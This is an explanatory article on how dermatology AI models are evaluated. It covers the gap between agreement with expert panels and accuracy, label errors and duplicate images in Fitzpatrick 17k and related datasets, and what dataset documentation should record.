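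Conformal prediction gives a list of diagnoses meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023) tested it on skin conditions, using majority labels to set the rate at 72%. Measured against the experts' individual answers, the lists fell short of that rate by 10% on average. Sampling from those answers instead of using majority labels closed the gap.

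### Comparing the model with dermatologists

A model's rate of agreement with a panel of dermatologists means little unless the reader knows how often other dermatologists agree with the same panel. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues proposed an early way to judge models when experts disagree. Dolphin and Knowles used their 78 SCIN cases to score three general-purpose AI models and one held-out dermatologist against the other two dermatologists' lists.

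| | First diagnosis matched the other two dermatologists' combined first choice | Any diagnosis was on either dermatologist's list |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out dermatologist | 28.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.1% | 55.1% |

The best model equalled the dermatologist on the strict measure and scored six points lower on the loose one. With 78 cases, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost some points because about a tenth of its diagnoses had no match on SCIN's list of conditions. All three models were cheap or mid-priced, so the figures are a lower bound on what AI could do at the time.

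A board-certified dermatologist achieved 29% agreement, a score that would be very low as a measure of accuracy. A model with the same score isn't necessarily as good as the dermatologist. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, using a simple probability model. If 60% of experts typically choose the majority answer, another expert will match it about 60% of the time, and the chance of matching it on 80 or more of 100 cases is about 1 in 60,000. When experts are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, an expert does no better than someone guessing.

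In a test on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous and 63% when they had split three to two. The test also compared radiologists with AI models at spotting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, using a score that combines missed findings and false alarms. The radiologists were more than 20 points ahead on unanimous cases, while the models were slightly ahead on split cases. Averaging over all cases would have obscured the large difference in skill on the unanimous ones.

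Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by how strongly the experts agreed, and the same would work for skin images. A model that falls well behind dermatologists on cases that every expert labeled psoriasis has a problem that an average over all rashes might hide. But the cases experts agree on are also the easy ones, and the experts could all be wrong.

A dermatologist and a model can also agree with the panel equally often but make errors of very different importance. The dermatologist may have written "contact dermatitis" instead of "eczema", which often leads to similar treatment, while the model may have written "haemangioma" instead of "melanoma". Testers should list the disagreements that would have changed a patient's treatment and have someone look at each.

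### When no better reference exists

Developers can fairly object that for most rashes, dermatologists' opinions are the only thing to test a model against. For acne, this objection almost fully justifies testing against image labels, and a model that agrees with dermatologists as often as they agree with one another has little room left to improve.

The objection is weaker for eczema, because tests can identify cases of ringworm and lymphoma that a panel has labelled as eczema. A tester could arrange skin scrapings for at least a random sample of scaly patches and report separately how often the model recognised ringworm.

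Even without a laboratory test, a better diagnosis than a panel's reading of photographs is usually available. In the Lithuanian study of phone pictures, two dermatologists each changed about a quarter of their diagnoses after examining the patients. The reference diagnosis can come from the examination, and from a later visit if there was one, while the model is still given only the photograph. The reference and the model are then less likely to share errors, because glare or missing detail in the photograph is less likely to mislead a dermatologist who has felt the rash and heard the patient's history.

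### What a score allows a developer to claim

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites Chen, Mermel and Liu, who wrote in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They advise that when the reference standard is subjective, testers should measure a model's agreement with it, include human readers for comparison, and avoid claiming accuracy.

| Reference in the test | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
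|---|---|---|
| Panel reading the same photographs | The model agrees with such a panel as often as other dermatologists do | The model has a given sensitivity or accuracy for the disease |
| Dermatologist who examined the patient | The model agrees with in-person diagnosis at a given rate | The model is right when it agrees, if a laboratory test could have settled the question and nobody did one |
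| Biopsy of every lesion | The model has a given accuracy on lesions that doctors choose to biopsy | The model has the same accuracy on ordinary spots |
| Scraping, swab or blood test for every patient | The model has a given accuracy on the kind of patients who were tested | The model has the same accuracy on people with other rashes |

In Google's teledermatology study, the model's first diagnosis matched the dermatologist panel's slightly more often than other dermatologists' first diagnoses did. Because the study measured agreement with the panel, it does not show that the model was more accurate than dermatologists. A developer reporting such a result should also report how often a second panel agreed with the first, because that shows how closely any reader could be expected to match the panel.

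## Checking the labels of an existing dataset

Most people who train or test a skin model use pictures that somebody else collected and labelled. They can't choose the reference standard, but they can find out what it was and estimate how often it is wrong. Fitzpatrick 17k, a public set of 16,577 skin photographs covering 114 conditions, is a good example because several teams have checked its labels in different ways and developers still use them.

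### Tracing each diagnosis to its source

Anyone checking the labels needs to know who diagnosed each image and on what evidence. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* describes how Groh, Harris and colleagues built Fitzpatrick 17k in 2021. They took 12,672 pictures from the online atlas DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico, and labelled each picture with the condition given in the atlas. They write that the labels are "not known to be confirmed by a biopsy". Some of the patients probably had a biopsy, but the dataset doesn't record which ones.

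Knowing which categories the makers left out also helps. Groh and colleagues dropped 22, including fungal, bacterial and viral infections, because the categories were too broad, the pictures were poor or the diseases were rare and inherited. If an atlas had mislabeled a picture of ringworm as eczema, the dataset would have no general ringworm class to move it to.

Third-party descriptions of a dataset are a poor substitute for its original documentation. *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* (Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists the melanomas in HAM10000 as labelled by consensus, although the dataset's makers had a pathology report for every one. A later audit of Fitzpatrick 17k gives its larger source as DermNet, but the larger source is DermaAmin, a different website.

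### Separating the cancers from the rest

Fitzpatrick 17k has 2,263 images labelled as malignant (about 14% of the total), including 573 melanomas and 182 skin lymphomas. The CLEAR Derm checklist calls for histopathology for cancers, but none of these labels has a recorded pathology report. The 236 images labelled as benign moles also lack pathology reports, and some could be melanomas. Looking at the images again can't replace the missing pathology, so the dataset is unsuitable for testing a cancer detector.

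Biopsy matters less for the 10,886 images of inflammatory conditions, because it wouldn't have settled the diagnosis for most rashes. The doctor who contributed a picture to an atlas may also have examined the patient, which could make the label better than one from a panel reading the photograph. But the dataset doesn't record whether the doctor did so either.

### Re-reading a sample

Groh and colleagues asked a board-certified dermatologist to judge a random sample of 504 images, about 3% of the dataset.

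| Dermatologist's judgement | Share of the 504 images |
|---|---|
| Clearly shows the labelled condition | 69.0% |
| Could be the labelled condition, but needs further tests | 19.2% |
| Resembles the condition, but not clearly diagnostic | 6.3% |
| Wrong label | 3.4% |
| Other | 2.0% |

A second dermatologist reviewed the same sample and confirmed the 3.4% error rate. This rate is best read as a minimum, because the dermatologist could neither confirm nor reject the label for another quarter of the images.

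The dermatologist was also judging an existing label, which makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake. Asking for a diagnosis without showing the label can cast doubt on correct labels, because dermatologists often disagree with those too. A sensible compromise is to have the dermatologist write down a short differential diagnosis before seeing the label, then judge whether the label could be right.

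*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) checked all the labels in Fitzpatrick 17k. It used 933 people recruited through a medical labelling app, which screens contributors and pays prizes for accuracy. The workers saw each picture with its label and answered whether the label was clearly wrong, with instructions to accept a label that was unlikely but possible. To combine the answers, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates each worker's skill and each image's difficulty. They concluded that 5,346 labels (32%) were wrong.

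That figure is probably much too high. Three dermatologists answered the same question for 400 of the images, and the majority called only 33 labels (8%) wrong. The crowd agreed with the dermatologists' majority on 67% of these images, while accepting every label would have produced 92% agreement. Many of the labels the crowd rejected may be correct labels for rare diseases or unusual cases, which can look wrong to someone who has seldom seen them.

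The dermatologists also agreed only moderately with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.42.

### Using biopsied images as a control

An earlier audit shows that experts also reject correct labels. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) examined six small datasets used for testing. Software ranked the images by how suspicious their labels looked, comparing each image with others of the same and different diagnoses. Three experts, one of them a board-certified dermatologist, then worked down the list and stopped after 58 acceptable labels in a row. The threshold was 58 because, if 5% of labels were wrong and in random order, the chance of 58 correct ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%.

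| Dataset | Images | Labels at least two experts called wrong | Labels all three called wrong | Near duplicates confirmed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE | 170 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| PH2 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverse Dermatology Images | 656 | 43 | 8 | 6 |
| Derm7pt | 2,022 | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 | 8 | 3 | 56 |
| SD-128 | 5,619 | 12 | 4 | 156 |

Every diagnosis in Diverse Dermatology Images comes from a biopsy, yet at least two experts rejected 43 of them (6.6%). A few of those may be pathology or filing errors, but most are probably lesions whose appearance doesn't match their diagnosis. The researchers therefore kept all the labels and warn against correcting biopsy results based on a lesion's appearance.

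The low counts for the larger datasets are weak evidence of better labels. The stopping rule works well only if the software ranks wrong labels near the top, and its ranking of label errors was no better than chance on Derm7pt and only slightly better on SD-128. If 1% of labels are wrong and the order is random, there is a 56% chance that the first 58 labels are all acceptable.

The rejected biopsy labels also make the 8% for Fitzpatrick 17k hard to interpret, because experts might reject nearly as many labels in a dataset without errors. A checker can measure how often experts reject correct labels by mixing biopsy-confirmed pictures of the same conditions into the sample without telling the readers. If the readers reject 7% of the biopsy-confirmed labels and 8% of the dataset's labels, the re-reading gives almost no evidence of mistakes in the dataset.

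Software could not replace the readers. The best of five detectors tested against the crowd's verdicts on Fitzpatrick 17k had an AUC of 0.58. Of the 100 labels each detector ranked as most suspicious, the crowd had rejected at most 35, about the same proportion as in the whole dataset.

### Putting a range on the error rate

An error rate from a sample needs a range around it. The Wilson interval is a standard choice that works for small percentages:

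(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of sampled labels that the readers called wrong, n is the number of images in the sample, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 17 wrong labels among Groh's 504 images, the interval runs from 2.1% to 5.3%. That would be about 350 to 880 wrong labels in the full dataset.

| Check of Fitzpatrick 17k | Labels called wrong | 95% interval |
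|---|---|---|
| One dermatologist, 504 images | 3.4% | 2.1–5.3% |
| Majority of three dermatologists, 400 images | 8.3% | 5.9–11.4% |
| Crowd workers, all images | 32% | Not a sample |

The second row describes the whole dataset only if the 400 images were representative. Gröger and colleagues drew 20 images from each of 20 bands, ordered by how likely the crowd thought an error was, so the sample is representative if the bands were equally large. The intervals account only for chance in which images were drawn, not for mistakes by the readers, which is why the first two intervals barely avoid overlapping even when the true rate is the same.

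An overall error rate can hide a much higher one for cancers. A random sample of 504 images from Fitzpatrick 17k should contain only about 17 melanomas. Even if a reader found no errors among them, the true error rate for melanoma labels could be as high as 16%.

It is better to sample cancers and other conditions separately, then weight the results by each group's share of the dataset. Suppose readers reject 20 of 200 cancer labels (10%) and 6 of 200 other labels (3%). Cancers make up 13.7% of Fitzpatrick 17k, so the overall rejection rate is 0.137 × 10% + 0.863 × 3%, or 4.0%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 6.5%.

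### Finding copies and repeated patients

If a test set contains near-copies of training images, a model can score well by memorizing the training images. The same problem arises when different photographs of one lesion, or of one patient, are split between the two sets.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, searched Fitzpatrick 17k with software that turns each image into a list of numbers and compares the lists. They checked the 1,425 most similar pairs by eye and confirmed that 1,402 were duplicates. Some were crops or mirror images, and others showed the same scene with and without flash. They also found pictures of plants, animals and X-rays in the dataset.

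Duplicates can expose wrong labels as well. The two copies had different diagnoses in 93 of the 1,425 pairs. If only one of the two can be right, at least 93 of the 2,850 labels (3.3%) are wrong. Some conflicts may be between overlapping names, since the dataset lists basal cell carcinoma and one of its subtypes as separate conditions. But two copies with the same wrong caption don't show up as a conflict.

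In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger and colleagues found 2,389 groups of near duplicates, the largest with 30 images. They report that near duplicates make up 21% of the dataset, but the published group sizes add up to 5,625 images, so about a third of the images have at least one near duplicate. If a tester holds out a random fifth of the images and a test image has one near duplicate, that duplicate has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

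Finding duplicate images takes little expert time. Software detected them in Fitzpatrick 17k with an AUC of 0.92, and all of its 1,000 highest-ranked pairs were real duplicates. In the 2023 audit, people without medical training confirmed duplicates in SD-128 about as well as experts did.

When a dataset has patient and lesion codes, they are more reliable than software, but users have to apply them. DermaMNIST is a version of HAM10000 with smaller images, and its 10,015 images show 7,470 lesions. Its makers split the images without keeping those of the same lesion together. To fix this, Abhishek and colleagues moved 778 of the 2,005 test images (39%) into the training set. They also found 18 pairs of images in HAM10000 that show the same lesion under two different codes, so even good codes need checking.

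### What cleaning does to the scores

Removing duplicates should lower a model's score if the model had memorized them. In the audit of six datasets, removing duplicates and irrelevant pictures changed the AUC of two existing models by at most one percentage point. Neither model had trained on the pictures, so memorization had little effect on this result.

The results for Fitzpatrick 17k were less consistent. Abhishek and colleagues removed duplicates and irrelevant pictures, which left 11,394 images. They then repeated Groh's experiments, using separate sets of images to choose the best version of each model and to report its score. Groh had used the same images for both. The table shows how often the model chose the correct condition out of 114.

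| Test images | Original dataset | Cleaned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Images a dermatologist had judged clearly diagnostic | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| All of Atlas Dermatologico | 27.4% | 16.6% |
| All of DermaAmin | 11.4% | 5.2% |

Abhishek and colleagues blame duplicates and the missing test set for the inflated original scores, but they caution that the two columns aren't directly comparable because they changed the training settings and cleaning removed about a third of the data. The 4.7% is suspicious enough to be worth checking before quoting. The model had more training images in that experiment than in the first one, and clearly diagnostic pictures ought to be easier than random ones, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation.

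One network's score on DermaMNIST also rose after the repair, from 73.5% to 82.5%. The repaired test set is smaller and the training set larger, so the rise doesn't mean that the leak was harmless. The same type of network scored 67.6% on 1,511 images from outside HAM10000.

Cleaning a dataset in this way does not confirm its diagnoses. When copies of an image had conflicting labels, Abhishek and colleagues deleted them all, because choosing the right label would have required a dermatologist, whose choice would still not have been confirmed by biopsy.

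### How unverified labels travel

Researchers who build on a public dataset may omit the warning about its labels. SkinCon, for example, combines 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k with 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images. Dermatologists labeled the visible signs, but the diagnoses for the 3,230 from Fitzpatrick 17k still come from the atlases that supplied the images.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4*, used SkinCon to teach a chatbot to describe skin. They state that biopsies confirmed only the part of SkinCon that came from Diverse Dermatology Images. They used 49,043 other images to teach diagnosis. In their own hospital collection, only the challenging cases had a biopsy. Nearly half of the 49,043 images (23,373) fall in a single class that combines melanomas with moles, so the chatbot can't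 learn the difference between them from that label.

In the final test, five dermatologists looked at 150 cases and the chatbot's answers, and agreed that about 81% of its diagnoses were correct or relevant. This figure measures whether dermatologists found the answers acceptable based on the pictures.

Studies from late 2026 still rely on these labels. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a SkinCon picture shows a cancer. They tested whether adding the picture to the signs that dermatologists had marked improved the predictions. It did on images like those in training, but it made the predictions worse on Diverse Dermatology Images. The unverified cancer labels may have contributed, but the cameras and the mix of diseases also differ between the two sets of images, so the experiment can't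 separate the causes.

*DermKG* (2026), a system that links diseases to their typical signs, was trained and tested on the 3,230 images, split at random within each disease. When Li and colleagues applied Abhishek's cleaned list to the same images for their skin tone study, only 2,217 remained, so *DermKG*'s test set probably contains near-copies of its training images. Li and colleagues ran their analysis on both the full and the cleaned set, which is a good way to check whether duplicates explain a finding, and got almost the same result.

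### Datasets built from captions

Newer collections pair images with text instead of a single label, and their sources are even harder to trace. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a million image-text pairs from YouTube videos, scientific articles, social media and forums, teaching material and two public datasets. The pairs include 403,563 images, each with two or three versions of its text.

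For a video, software paired each still image with what the speaker was saying at about that moment. A language model then corrected medical terms and summarised the text. Yan and colleagues document these steps well and name the types of source. But none of the steps checks whether a diagnosis is right, and the evidence behind a caption from a hospital's case report is very different from the evidence behind a Reddit post. Dermatologists labelled SCIN, one of the two public datasets, from photographs.

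*MM-Skin* (2025) uses nearly 10,000 image-text pairs from professional textbooks. A textbook diagnosis is more likely to be right than one from a forum, but textbooks can also include cases that nobody biopsied. To find out whether a biopsy confirmed a cancer diagnosis, users of either collection would have to check the original source of each picture.

### How many studies report biopsy labels

The best count of biopsy labels in published research is now several years old. Daneshjou and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of dermatology AI published between January 2015 and November 2020. Of the 56 that dealt with skin cancer, 36 (64%) had pathology results for every cancer in their data. The others either used weaker labels for some cancers or didn't report how they had confirmed the diagnoses.

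Outside researchers also couldn't check most of the images, because only 24% of the roughly 1.07 million images in the 70 studies were publicly available. Several of the most commonly used public atlases didn't specify how the diagnoses were made.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count for skin cancer since. The closest newer evidence is the 2025 review of AI for genital skin conditions, which found that few studies had validated their diagnoses.

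### What the documentation must state

A dataset's documentation should give later users enough information to repeat these checks:

- the basis of each diagnosis: pathology report, laboratory test, follow-up and its length, examination in person, reading of a photograph, or a caption copied from elsewhere
- for biopsies, whether the doctor removed all or part of the lesion, and how many pathologists read the slide
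- for image labels, how many people read each picture, their training, what they knew about the patient and each reader's own answer
- the original source of every picture, including pictures from other datasets
- a code for each patient and each lesion
- a fixed division into training, validation and test images, and the method used to look for near duplicates
- the conditions and doubtful cases that the makers left out
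- the estimated error rate, with its range and the method behind it, given separately for cancers and other conditions and for light and dark skin
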